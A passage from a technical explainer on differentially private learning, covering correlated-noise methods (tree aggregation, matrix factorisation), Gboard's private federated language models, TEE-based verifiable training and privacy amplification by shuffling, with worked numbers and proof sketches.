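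Tree aggregation does better over long runs. For eight rounds, the server computes 15 partial sums: the eight single rounds, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the groups 1–4 and 5–8, and the total 1–8. It adds independent noise to each sum once. A person who took part in round 5 affects four partial sums (5, 5–6, 5–8 and 1–8), so the whole list has sensitivity √4 = 2. Adding noise with standard deviation 2 to every partial sum gives the same guarantee as one release at σ = 1.

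The server then builds each running sum from as few partial sums as possible:

| Running sum after round | Partial sums used | Noise with the tree | Noise with independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

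Over eight rounds, the tree's running sums are mostly noisier than with independent noise, but the tree's noise grows much more slowly with the number of rounds. When n is a power of two, one person affects log₂n + 1 partial sums, and each running sum uses at most log₂n of them. The noise in the worst running sum is therefore √(log₂n · (log₂n + 1)). For 1,024 rounds this is 10.5, compared with 32 for independent noise.

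The server can do this within ordinary gradient descent by adding the noise of the new running sum in each round and subtracting the noise of the old one. In round 4, for example, it adds the noise of partial sum 1–4 and subtracts the noise of partial sums 1–2 and 3, which it added earlier. A single gradient can be noisier than in DP-SGD, but later rounds cancel much of the noise.

The server computes each model it releases from the noisy partial sums, so the guarantee covers all the released models. The proof doesn't depend on who takes part when, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order. The proof must account for later gradients depending on earlier noisy models. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) shows that this dependence doesn't weaken the guarantee when the noise is Gaussian.

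Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD without amplification at every privacy level. At moderate to large ε, it was also more accurate than DP-SGD with amplification for the same amount of computation. At smaller ε, DP-FTRL needed somewhat more computation to match DP-SGD with amplification.

### When people take part more than once

A second participation can more than double the privacy loss, because the same partial sum can include both contributions. In the eight-round tree, a person who takes part in rounds 1 and 5 appears once in six partial sums and twice in the total for rounds 1–8. The squared sensitivity is 6 + 2² = 10, compared with 4 for a single participation. If they take part in rounds 1 and 2 instead, they appear once in each of the two single-round sums and twice in the sums for rounds 1–2, 1–4 and 1–8, so the squared sensitivity is 2 + 3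 × 2² = 14.

When the noise is fixed, the zCDP measure of privacy loss, ρ, is proportional to the squared sensitivity. A second participation therefore multiplies ρ by 2.5 if it comes four rounds after the first, and by 3.5 if it comes in the next round.

The first published privacy analysis of DP-FTRL was wrong for runs that used one tree over several passes. It overlooked that one person could contribute to several single rounds, and more than once to a larger partial sum. Kairouz and colleagues corrected the theorem and reran the affected experiments. In the corrected results for training with many passes, DP-FTRL starts to outperform amplified DP-SGD at a larger ε than they first reported. A simpler option is to start a new tree for each pass and add up the privacy losses.

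### Matrix factorisation

The tree is only one way of correlating the noise. A simpler scheme cancels part of the previous round's noise. The server forms a fading sum of the gradients, in which each earlier round counts for a fraction β of the one after it, and adds fresh noise z_t:

y_t = g_t + βg_{t−1} + β²g_{t−2} + … + z_t.

It then computes the gradient for the training step as

y_t − βy_{t−1} = g_t + z_t − βz_{t−1}.

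The privacy analysis has to cover only the fading sums. A person who takes part once contributes to them with weights 1, β, β², …, so the squared sensitivity is at most 1 + β² + β⁴ + … = 1/(1 − β²). In the running sum of the gradients, the most recent noise draw has weight 1 and each earlier draw has weight 1 − β. A larger β cancels more noise but also increases the sensitivity. For 1,024 rounds, β = 1 − 1/√1,024 ≈ 0.97 is a good choice. The squared sensitivity is then 16.3, and the noise in the noisiest running sum has standard deviation 5.7, about half that of the tree.

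In general, write A for the matrix that turns gradients into running sums. It has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any factorisation A = BH gives a private method. The server adds independent noise Z to HG, where the rows of G are the gradients, and multiplies the result by B:

B(HG + Z) = AG + BZ.

If each person participates only once, the sensitivity is the length of the longest column of H. The noise in each running sum depends on the length of the matching row of B, so an engineer can search for the factorisation that minimises the product of these two lengths. Independent noise corresponds to setting H to the identity matrix, and the tree method corresponds to an H whose rows compute the partial sums.

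| Noise for 1,024 rounds, one participation each | Standard deviation in the worst running sum |
|---|---|
| Independent | 32 |
| Tree aggregation | 10.5 |
| Cancelling 97% of the previous round's noise | 5.7 |
| Best method with the same cancellation pattern in every round | 3.3 |

The best method in the table uses the square root of A for both factors. In each round the server adds fresh noise and subtracts half of the previous round's noise, an eighth of the noise from the round before that, a sixteenth from the one before that, and so on. Over time, these subtractions remove almost all of the noise added in each round.

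To do this exactly, the server needs every earlier noise vector, each as large as the model. Pillutla and colleagues describe an approximation called BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz), which stores only a few running totals of past noise, with older noise counting for less. With four such totals, its error was almost the same as that of the best method in the table.

Repeated participation affects these methods much as it affects the tree. If someone takes part twice, b rounds apart, their two series of weights in the fading sums overlap, and the squared sensitivity becomes about (2 + 2β^b)/(1 − β²). With β ≈ 0.97, a second participation in the next round multiplies ρ by 3.9, but one 100 rounds later multiplies it by only 2.1. In general, k participations multiply ρ by a factor between k, when they are far apart, and k², when they overlap completely. The server therefore has to limit the number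 of participations and enforce a minimum gap between them.

*Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) extended matrix factorisation to training with several passes over the data and showed how to compute the sensitivity and the best matrices. The method is also useful where sampling is possible. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 that Pillutla and colleagues reproduce, correlated noise without sampling was more accurate than independent noise with sampling when ε was about 3 or higher. Correlated noise with sampling was better than independent noise at every ε tested.

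### Gboard, 2022 to 2024

The first production model trained with DP-FTRL predicted the next word for Gboard users typing in Spanish. McMahan and Thakurta describe it as, to their knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on users' data and announced with a formal differential privacy guarantee. The model had about 1.3 million parameters and was trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 devices in each round. Each phone recorded when it took part and waited at least 24 hours before taking part again. The guarantee was ρ = 0.81 for all the data on a device, or ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By comparison, the US Census Bureau chose ρ = 2.63 for the 2020 census.

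*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty further models, with ρ between about 0.2 and 2. All the models in the table below were trained with 6,500 devices per round and a noise multiplier of 7, so the differences in ρ come from how long training lasted and how often devices took part.

| Next-word model | Rounds | Wait between participations | Most rounds per device | Shortest gap in rounds | Estimated devices | ρ |
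|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 530 | 48 hours | 8 | 54 | 0.83 million | 1.86 |
| English, US, first version | 2,800 | 48 hours | 7 | 371 | 13 million | 1.31 |
| German, Germany | 930 | 48 hours | 4 | 212 | 3.2 million | 0.48 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 3,600 | 144 hours | 3 | 909 | 16.6 million | 0.45 |
| Spanish, Spain | 1,900 | 144 hours | 3 | 526 | 4.2 million | 0.35 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 144 hours | 2 | 622 | 15 million | 0.25 |

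The number of available devices limits the gap. If every device takes part once before any takes part again, the gap is the number of devices divided by 6,500, which would be about 647 rounds for Spain but only 128 for Portugal. A strong guarantee is therefore much harder to achieve in Portugal. Longer waiting times increase the gap but can slow training.

The large rounds help for the same reason as in the Reddit experiment. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 devices and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 devices and a noise multiplier of 7. The noise in the average is the same in both cases, and accuracy was about the same, but the larger noise multiplier gives far better privacy. Starting from a model pretrained on public web text also saved about 1,000 rounds.

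In live tests, the private networks clearly outperformed the simpler word-frequency models they replaced in five European languages. In Germany, for example, users picked the suggested words 8% more often. The private networks performed about as well as neural networks trained without privacy, with the rate at which users picked suggestions changing by between −0.4% and +0.2% in the US, Brazil and India.

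By February 2024 Gboard had more than 30 such models. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) report that the models' ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and call this the largest known deployment of user-level differential privacy. The models for Brazil and for Spanish speakers in Latin America had the lowest ε. The Brazilian model used matrix factorisation and more than 12,000 devices per round, each taking part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. In Spain, replacing the tree with matrix factorisation reduced ε from 5.37 to 3.42 without more devices per round.

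These guarantees apply to each device, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has less protection than the stated ρ implies. Xu and colleagues also don't count the privacy loss from tuning, which they describe as modest.

People also had to trust Google to run the server as described, because no one outside the company could check what the server did with the updates or whether it added the noise. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) lists the safeguards: access controls, code review, a rule that several people must approve sensitive actions, and immediate aggregation of updates. For some models, secure aggregation hid individual updates from the server.

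### Training in protected hardware

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a new system that Google built to make this checkable. It uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware that runs known code on data its operator cannot read and can prove which code it ran. Phones no longer compute updates. They upload their training data in encrypted form, and TEEs on Google's servers do the training:

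1. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key management service, which itself runs in a cluster of TEEs. The phone checks that the service's software appears in a public log.
2. The phone checks that the log also contains the access policy for its data. The policy includes the complete Python training program and digital fingerprints of the software that may run it.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. It has nothing more to do.
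4. When Google starts the training, the key service gives decryption keys only to TEEs that can prove they are running the software named in the policy.
5. One TEE runs the training program and passes parts of the work to others. In the reported experiments there were as few as 14 machines.
6. The program releases noisy versions of the model. Everything else leaves the TEEs only in encrypted form.

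Anyone can read the program in the public log and check how it clips updates and adds noise. The keys also expire, for example after 30 days. No TEE should be able to read the data after that, but the key service enforces the limit only on a best-effort basis.

If a program that crashed could restart from any earlier point, it might release the same round twice with different noise, and someone could average the two results to remove some of the noise. The key service therefore records how far each program has got. Suppose a program saves its state after every round, releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It can restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

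The design lets raw data leave the phone, though keeping it there was once a defining feature of federated learning. In 2024 Google researchers had proposed a new definition, under which people control which programs may use their data, wherever those programs run.

### What the new system gained

Collecting the uploads first lets the training program choose who takes part in each round, whether or not their phones are available. It can use every upload once before reusing any, which gives the largest possible gap between a person's participations.

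Daly and colleagues measured the effect on coverage with a Japanese model. Both systems used 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices. The earlier system ran for 38 days, during which 35.5 million devices were available but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received work and 6.5 million received it but never finished. The TEE system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. It also removed a bias in the earlier system, which had favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times.

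The effect on privacy comes from an English model, again with 6,500 devices per round:

| After 5,000 rounds | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds per device | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The gap of 1,822 rounds is about the number needed to process 11.8 million uploads at 6,500 per round. If participations never overlapped, the required noise would grow with the square root of their number, so going from eight participations to three would reduce it by a factor of 1.63. The actual factor was 1.85, and the rest of the reduction presumably comes from the wider spacing and from noise correlations that the program fitted to it. Daly and colleagues add that these correlations harm the model less at a given noise multiplier, so the comparison understates the improvement.

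The system was also tested live on Gboard, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model from the TEE system had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the English model then in use, recalculated for the same type of noise. Typing speed and how often people corrected words did not differ significantly. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

With Bun and Steinke's conversion and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the new model (ρ = 0.215) has ε ≈ 4.7 and the old one (ρ = 0.641) has ε ≈ 8.3. Google's published ε values for earlier models use tighter conversions. The formula that turns ρ = 0.81 into ε = 8.9 would give 4.3 and 7.8 for these two models. Since the noise is Gaussian and the analysis doesn't rely on sampling, ρ also limits how well an observer can identify participants. An observer who wrongly flags 1% of non-participants could correctly identify at most 5% of participants for the new model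 and 12% for the old one.

So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Larger models may need TEEs with graphics processors and faster communication between machines. Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration per model. The choice of configuration matters because the required noise jumps each time a longer run makes some devices join one more round, so the researchers suggest stopping just before a jump.

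Other companies also train on users' devices. Apple built a federated system that led to models for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard. Meta's system, Papaya, makes more limited use of TEEs than Google's does, because phones still compute the updates and the TEEs only combine them. Papaya also lets phones report whenever they finish, so fast ones don't have to wait for slow ones. Daly and colleagues describe their own system as the first federated system whose central differential privacy guarantee outsiders can verify.

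### What people still have to trust

With verification, people no longer have to trust Google's internal procedures, but they do have to trust AMD and Intel, whose chips isolate the data and attest to the software. They also depend on someone reading the published programs. The TEE ensures that the program in the policy is the one that runs, but the program's author is responsible for adding enough noise, and a program with a mistake in its privacy accounting would still run. People also rely on the phone's software to carry out the checks before it uploads anything.

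The hardware also has known weaknesses. An operator who can't read a TEE's memory may still learn something from side channels, which are observable effects of a computation such as its timing or pattern of memory use. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have security limitations, and they mention side channels as an exception to their guarantee when a company keeps part of its data processing secret. Differential privacy doesn't cover a leak of the raw data during training, and the new system holds encrypted copies of that data for millions of people in one place.

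Daly and colleagues don't claim any amplification by sampling, even though their program could easily choose uploads at random. The operator can't read the uploads but can see which ones each round uses, so the choice isn't secret from the operator. Daly and colleagues suggest that the system could shuffle the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or that the program could request more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them. Either would lower the provable ρ without changing the noise.

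## Why shuffling reports strengthens privacy

Gboard's guarantees depend on a server, or a program in protected hardware, that adds noise after people's data arrives. In the shuffle model, the devices add the noise themselves. They need much less noise than in the local model, because an observer who wants one person's answer also has to work out which of the shuffled reports is theirs.

### From Chrome's noisy reports to Prochlo

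Google engineers built a shuffler before anyone had worked out how much privacy shuffling adds. They had been running RAPPOR, a system that collects statistics from the Chrome browser under local differential privacy. Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) write in *PROCHLO* that RAPPOR processed up to billions of reports a day but gave developers no useful signal in a substantial fraction of cases. Among a billion reports, the noise could hide an answer that a million people had given.

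In one of their examples, a company wants to know which of 100 system functions each of 1,000 apps uses, which makes 100,000 combinations. Their rule of thumb is that the number of reports must be the square of ten times the number of possibilities, so the company needs a trillion reports. If it sorts the reports by function first, each of the 100 groups needs only 100 million reports. However, each group's label then reveals, without any noise, that its members used that function.

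Their solution, called Encode, Shuffle, Analyze, splits the work between three programs:

1. The encoder runs on the person's device. It removes unnecessary details, can add noise, and can break the data into fragments that it sends separately. For example, it can send three film ratings as three pairs, so that no report contains the whole set. It encrypts each report in two layers.
2. The shuffler removes the outer layer of encryption but can't read the contents. It deletes arrival times and network addresses and collects reports for a period such as a day. It then drops any group with too few members and forwards the rest in random order.
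3. The analyzer removes the inner layer and computes the statistics.

The shuffler adds noise to the minimum group size. With a fixed minimum, one person's report could decide whether a group appears, and an observer who knew about the other members could detect that report.

Bittau and colleagues could prove differential privacy for the encoder's noise and for the noisy minimum, but they gave no bound that included the privacy gained from shuffling. Two groups independently gave such bounds in 2018.

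### The shuffle model

Cheu and colleagues describe a protocol as three programs. The local randomizer R turns one person's data into one or more messages. The shuffler S takes the messages of all n people and outputs them in a uniformly random order. The analyzer A computes the result from the shuffled messages.

The protocol is (ε, δ)-differentially private in the shuffle model if the output of S is. The definition places no condition on A, because further processing can't weaken the guarantee. Neighbouring datasets here contain the same n people and differ in one person's data. Without S, the definition reduces to the local model.

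### Shuffled answers to a yes/no question

Suppose each person has one bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and reports it truthfully with probability e^ε₀/(e^ε₀ + 1). This is randomized response with a local guarantee of ε₀. The same reports arise if each person flips a fair coin and reports the result with probability

γ = 2/(e^ε₀ + 1),

and otherwise tells the truth. Half of the coin flips happen to match the true answer, so the probability of a false report is γ/2 = 1/(e^ε₀ + 1), as before.

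After shuffling, the list of bits reveals only how many ones it contains, because anyone who knew that number could generate a list with the same distribution by placing the ones at random. So we only need to ask how well the count hides one person's bit.

Take n = 10,000, ε₀ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Then γ = 0.238, and about 2,384 people report coin flips. Suppose an unusually well-informed observer knows which people flipped coins and everyone else's true answer, and the person they are targeting told the truth. After subtracting the known answers, the observer is left with the target's bit plus the number of ones among 2,384 coin flips. That number averages 1,192, with a standard deviation of √(2,384/4) ≈ 24.

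If the remaining total is 1,217, one standard deviation above the average, either the person's bit is 0 and the coins gave 1,217 ones, or the bit is 1 and the coins gave 1,216. The second case is more likely by a factor of 1,217/1,168, or about 1.04, so the observer's odds change by only about 4%. Without shuffling, the person's report could change the odds by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

To turn this into an ε, treat the coin flips as Gaussian noise with standard deviation 24.4 on a count of sensitivity 1. The standard rule √(2·log(1.25/δ))/σ, with σ = 24.4, gives ε ≈ 0.22. This is an approximation, because the noise is binomial. Cheu and colleagues prove a bound for the binomial case in three steps:

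1. They fix the set of people who flip coins and bound the ratio of neighbouring binomial probabilities, as in the example, for all but a fraction δ/2 of outcomes.
2. They account for the chance that the person of interest also flipped a coin, in which case the output doesn't depend on that person's answer.
3. They show that the number of coin flippers is very unlikely to fall far below its average.

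For the example, their formula gives ε ≈ 0.38.

The real guarantee is better than either figure. The textbook rule gives a loose 0.22, while the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives 0.15. A real observer also doesn't know who flipped a coin, which raises the standard deviation of the count from 24 to 32, and the person of interest may have flipped one too. *Fixed-Composition Shuffle Asymptotics in the Full-Support Gaussian Regime* (Shvets, 2026) derives a normal approximation that includes both effects. In Gaussian differential privacy notation, it is μ = (e^ε₀ − 1)/√(n·e^ε₀), or 0.0235 here.

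| One-bit reports, n = 10,000, ε₀ = 2, δ = 10⁻⁶ | ε |
|---|---|
| No shuffling | 2 |
| Cheu and colleagues' proved bound | 0.38 |
| Normal approximation, textbook rule | 0.22 |
| Same noise, exact Gaussian formula | 0.15 |
| Shvets's normal approximation | 0.084 |

Shvets warns that a normal approximation does not certify privacy for a finite number of people. But for one-bit reports, a computer can add up the binomial probabilities exactly. At ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, when everyone else's true answer is no, the exact ε is 0.105 for 1,000 people and 0.029 for 10,000. This tenfold increase in people reduces ε by a factor of 3.6, slightly more than √10.

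The analyst can estimate the true number of yes answers by subtracting the expected γn/2 ones from coin flips and dividing by 1 − γ. With 10,000 people and ε₀ = 2, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 43 people. At ε = 0.22, the cautious figure for the shuffled survey, the standard deviation would be about 450 for a local survey and about 6 for a trusted server that added Laplace noise to the true count.

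### How little noise is enough

According to Cheu and colleagues, it is enough for an average of (64/ε²)·log(4/δ) participants to answer by coin flip, if ε is below 1 and not too small for the number of participants. For ε close to 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 973 people. In a survey of a million, fewer than one person in a thousand has to answer at random, and the estimate is typically off by about 22 people.

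The local guarantee is then ε₀ ≈ 7.6. The earlier figure of ln n ≈ 14 for a million participants is a rough estimate that omits the constants and the dependence on δ.

There is also a limit to how weak the local guarantee can be. Suppose R outputs a certain message with probability p for a healthy person and p′ for someone with a rare disease. If everyone is healthy, the chance that the message appears anywhere in the shuffled list is at most np. If one person has the disease, it is at least p′. The shuffled list can satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy only if

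p′ ≤ e^ε·np + δ.

R itself is therefore (ε + ln n, δ)-differentially private. For a million people and ε = 1, its ε₀ is at most 14.8. Shuffling can't make a report private if its content identifies the sender, however many people take part.

This argument applies to protocols in which everyone sends one message through the same randomizer R. These protocols are still weaker than a trusted server on some tasks. One such task is finding an attribute that is nearly the most common among d yes/no attributes. With a trusted server, the number of people needed grows like log d. Cheu and colleagues prove that in a one-message shuffle protocol, it must grow at least as fast as d^(1/17).

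People can also send several messages each, which helps when summing numbers. To report 0.4 in four bits, a device multiplies 0.4 by 4 to get 1.6. It sets the first bit to 1, the second to 1 with probability 0.6, and the last two to 0. The bits average 0.4 in expectation, and the rounding affects only one of them. The device then adds noise to each bit, and the shuffler mixes the bits from all the devices. If each of n people sends about ε√n bits, or 1,000 bits for a million people at ε = 1, the error is within a logarithmic factor of a trusted server's. Cheu and colleagues note that such sums are enough to run gradient descent.

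### A theorem for any local randomizer

The coin-flip argument works only for one-bit reports. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018) prove in *Amplification by Shuffling* that shuffling amplifies the privacy of every local randomizer with a pure ε₀ guarantee (δ = 0), whether the report is a bit, a word or a vector.

Their theorem permutes the people first and then collects the reports one at a time. Each person may use a different randomizer, and the analyst may choose it after seeing all the earlier reports, as long as every possible choice is ε₀-private. Define

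ε₁ = 2e^(2ε₀)·(e^ε₀ − 1)/n.

Then for every δ > 0 the whole list of reports is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε ≤ ε₁·√(2n·log(1/δ)) + nε₁(e^ε₁ − 1).

When ε₀ is below 1/2, the number of people n is at least 1,000 and δ is below 1/100, this simplifies to ε ≤ 12ε₀·√(log(1/δ)/n). The bound on ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The natural proof of this, which treats each report as a random sample from the people who haven't reported yet, gives no amplification for the last report and very little for those just before it. The first report comes from one of n people, the second from one of n − 1, and so on, until the last has to come from the only person left.

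Erlingsson and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only one thing secret, the position of the protected person:

1. Build the random order in two stages. Put the protected person at the front of a line and everyone else behind them in random order. Then pick a position I uniformly from 1 to n, and swap the protected person with whoever stands there. The result is a uniformly random order. The proof holds even if the observer knows the line before the swap.
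2. Look at the reports one at a time. Report i comes from the protected person if I = i. Otherwise it comes from the person who stood at position i before the swap, whose data is the same in both neighbouring datasets. (The first report is slightly different, because the swap can bring anyone to the front, but the same argument applies.) Each step therefore uses the protected person's data with some probability p, as in a randomly sampled training step.
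3. Bound p. It starts at 1/n, but the earlier reports may contain evidence about I. Compare I = i with any other value I = j. Among the first i − 1 places, the two resulting lines differ in at most two, the front and position j. One report can change the observer's odds by a factor of at most e^ε₀, so two can change them by at most e^(2ε₀). Hence p ≤ e^(2ε₀)/n.
4. Apply the sampling formula. Using the protected person's data with probability p changes the distribution of a report by at most p(e^ε₀ − 1), measured as an ε. Replacing their data by different data takes two such changes, one to remove the old data and one to put in the new. Each step is therefore ε₁-private.
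5. Apply strong composition to the n steps.

The √n comes from applying strong composition in the last step. Each report reveals an amount of order 1/n about the protected person, so the total over n reports is of order √n · 1/n = 1/√n.

### What the theorem gives in numbers

For a million people and δ = 10⁻⁶, the full formula gives:

| Local guarantee ε₀ | ε after shuffling | Change |
|---|---|---|
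| 0.5 | 0.019 | 27 times lower |
| 1 | 0.13 | 7 times lower |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 times lower |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2 times higher |

At ε₀ = 0.5 the improvement is large, although the constants and the √log(1/δ) factor keep it far below a factor of √n = 1,000. Above ε₀ ≈ 1.75 the formula gives no improvement. Shuffling can't make reports less private, so the guarantee at ε₀ = 2 is still 2.

The cause is a factor that grows like e^(3ε₀). Two of the three powers of e^(ε₀) come from the third step of the proof, which assumes that both reports give the observer as much evidence as the local guarantee allows. Under this assumption, the observer can become 55 times as sure of the protected person's position at ε₀ = 2. The remaining power comes from the sampling formula.

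This looseness is an artifact of the proof. For one-bit reports with the same n, ε₀ and δ, Shvets's approximation gives an ε of about 0.007. Erlingsson and colleagues note that the bound for one-bit reports grows only as e^(ε₀/2) and leave a better general bound to future work. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar later proved the same growth rate for all local randomizers in *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020), which lowers the general guarantee at ε₀ = 2 to about 0.06.

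The original theorem is already useful for small ε₀, especially for repeated surveys. Erlingsson and colleagues also state it in terms of Rényi differential privacy, which amounts to ρ-zCDP with ρ = 2e^(4ε₀)·(e^ε₀ − 1)²/n. With a million people and ε₀ = 0.5, one survey has ρ ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻⁶. Repeating it daily for a year gives ρ ≈ 0.0023, which converts to ε ≈ 0.36 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Without shuffling, the local guarantees would add up to more than 180 under basic composition. The 0.36 figure holds only if nothing links a person's reports from different days.

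### Noise before or after shuffling

The theorem applies to an algorithm that shuffles people's data and then adds noise. A real system that worked in this order would have to give the shuffler everyone's true data, so the devices add noise first and the shuffler mixes the noisy reports. If every device uses the same randomizer, both orders produce the same distribution of reports, and the privacy guarantee still holds.

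If the randomizers differ, a report's form can reveal who sent it. For example, suppose a million phones take part but 10,000 of them run an old version of the software that adds a recognisable kind of noise. Erlingsson and colleagues prove that each person then gets the amplification for a crowd the size of their own group. At ε₀ = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the simplified bound gives an ε of about 0.018 for a crowd of a million but 0.18 for the owners of the 10,000 old phones.

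This also limits the analyst's freedom to choose randomizers based on earlier reports. That freedom is useful when one party holds all the data and processes it in random order, as in training on a shuffled dataset. In a survey where devices add noise before shuffling, the guarantee covers a group only if all its members would use the same randomizer regardless of earlier reports.

### What the other participants have to do

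In the yes/no survey, other people's random answers hide each person's report. An attacker who runs fake accounts knows what those accounts sent and can subtract it. If 9,000 of the 10,000 participants in the worked example are fake, only the 1,000 real participants' answers help hide each report, and ε rises from about 0.08 to about 0.3.

Cheu and colleagues point out that the extra messages do no further harm as long as they don't depend on honest people's data, so the n in their bounds can be a lower limit on the number of honest participants. An engineer who thinks up to half the accounts might be fake should calculate ε for half as many people. Bittau and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which an attacker surrounds one person's data with only fake reports, but they don't cover defences against it.

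The basic theorem also assumes one report per person. Prochlo's encoder breaks this assumption when it splits a person's data into fragments. If the number of fragments is fixed and each has its own noise, composition gives a valid total privacy loss, as it does for Cheu and colleagues' sums. Erlingsson and colleagues conclude that the effect on privacy of fragments that overlap or repeat information still needs a formal analysis.

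### What the shuffler must not reveal

The proofs assume that the shuffler outputs only the reports, in random order, and that the set of participants is fixed. In practice, a device may send a report because something private has just happened on it. For example, if a phone reports only when its owner is abroad, the presence of its report reveals the trip, however noisy the contents are. Prochlo's daily batches and minimum group sizes make such inferences harder, but Erlingsson and colleagues' analysis doesn't include these measures.

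The shuffler must also stay independent of the data collector. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) states the usual form of this assumption, in which each device encrypts its noisy report with the collector's public key and the shuffler does not collude with the collector. A dishonest shuffler acting alone learns who sent reports and when, but can't read them. If it tells the collector who sent which report, the collector has all the information it would have had in the local model.

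An outside company, several servers or protected hardware can run the shuffler, which makes the collector less likely to trace reports to their senders. If the collector traces them anyway, people have only their local guarantee, ε₀. In the million-person survey, only 973 answers are random, so almost any report the collector can trace reveals its sender's true answer.

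## Tighter bounds for shuffled reports

Devices often need an ε₀ above 1 to send useful reports, but at that level the first general theorem is far weaker than the bound for one-bit reports. Two later proof methods closed most of this gap. Both count the reports from other people that could equally well have come from the target, the person being protected.

### The privacy blanket

In randomized response with k options, a device sometimes reports the true answer and otherwise picks one of the k options at random. Like the coin flips in the yes/no survey, these random picks carry no information about anyone and hide the target's report. Balle, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model*, show that the output of every private randomizer has a random part that doesn't depend on the device's data, even when it isn't explicitly built in.

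Write R_x(y) for the probability that the randomizer sends message y when the person's data is x. For each message y, let b(y) be the lowest such probability over all possible data. The sum of b(y) over all messages is a number γ between 0 and 1, and every output distribution splits into two parts:

R_x = γ·ω + (1 − γ)·rest_x, with ω(y) = b(y)/γ.

The distribution ω is the same for everyone, and Balle and colleagues call it the privacy blanket. For randomized response with k options, γ = k/(e^ε₀ + k − 1). At ε₀ = 2, this is 24% for a yes/no question and 61% for one with ten options. No ε₀-private randomizer has γ below e^(−ε₀), because a message's probability under one input is at least e^(−ε₀) times its probability under any other.

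The proof gives the observer extra help and shows that the target is still hidden:

1. Each person other than the target draws a report from the blanket with probability γ, and otherwise from their own rest_x.
2. The observer learns who drew from the second part and what they sent. After discarding those reports, the observer has the target's report mixed with about γn blanket reports.
3. The proof compares this remaining set for two possible values of the target's data, x and x′.

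Suppose the remaining set contains m reports. If all of them came from the blanket, the set's probability would be a product of ω values. Putting the target's report in a random place multiplies that probability by the average of R_x(y)/ω(y) over the m reports. Substituting this into the hockey-stick formula and averaging over m gives

δ ≤ (1/(γn)) · E[max(0, L₁ + … + L_M)], with Lᵢ = (R_x(Wᵢ) − e^ε·R_x′(Wᵢ))/ω(Wᵢ).

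Here the Wᵢ are independent draws from the blanket, and M is binomial with n trials and probability γ. Each Lᵢ has a negative mean, 1 − e^ε, so the sum is positive only if an unusually large share of the reports favours x. This becomes less likely as n grows.

Balle and colleagues could not compute this expectation exactly, so they bounded it with standard inequalities for sums of independent variables. For ε₀ above 1, the resulting ε grows in proportion to e^ε₀·√(log(1/δ)/n), whereas the first theorem has a factor of e^(3ε₀) in place of e^ε₀. Their bound requires every device to use the same randomizer, chosen in advance.

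### Clones

Feldman and colleagues compare other people's reports directly with the target's. Let x₀ and x₁ be two possible values of the target's data. By the definition of local privacy, R_x(y) is at least e^(−ε₀)·R_x₀(y) and at least e^(−ε₀)·R_x₁(y), whatever another person's data x may be. We can therefore write

R_x = ½e^(−ε₀)·R_x₀ + ½e^(−ε₀)·R_x₁ + (1 − e^(−ε₀))·rest_x.

Another person's report is a clone with probability e^(−ε₀), meaning that it is distributed exactly as if it came from the target's data. On average, half of the clones are distributed like reports from x₀ and half like reports from x₁. In a survey of 10,000 people with ε₀ = 2, the target has about 1,350 clones on average.

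The next steps reduce any randomizer to a comparison of two pairs of counts:

1. Give each person other than the target a label: 0 for a clone of x₀, 1 for a clone of x₁ and 2 for anything else. The target's label is 0 if their data is x₀ and 1 if it is x₁.
2. Shuffle the labels. Someone who knows everyone else's data can now generate the reports without knowing the target's. For a 0 they draw from R_x₀, and for a 1 from R_x₁. For a 2 they pick an unused person other than the target at random and draw from that person's rest_x.
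3. The reports therefore reveal no more than the shuffled labels do, and shuffled labels reveal only the number of 0s and the number of 1s.

Let C be the number of clones, which is binomial with n − 1 trials and probability e^(−ε₀). Let A be the number of clones that imitate x₀, which is binomial with C trials and probability ½. The observer must distinguish (A + 1, C − A) from (A, C − A + 1).

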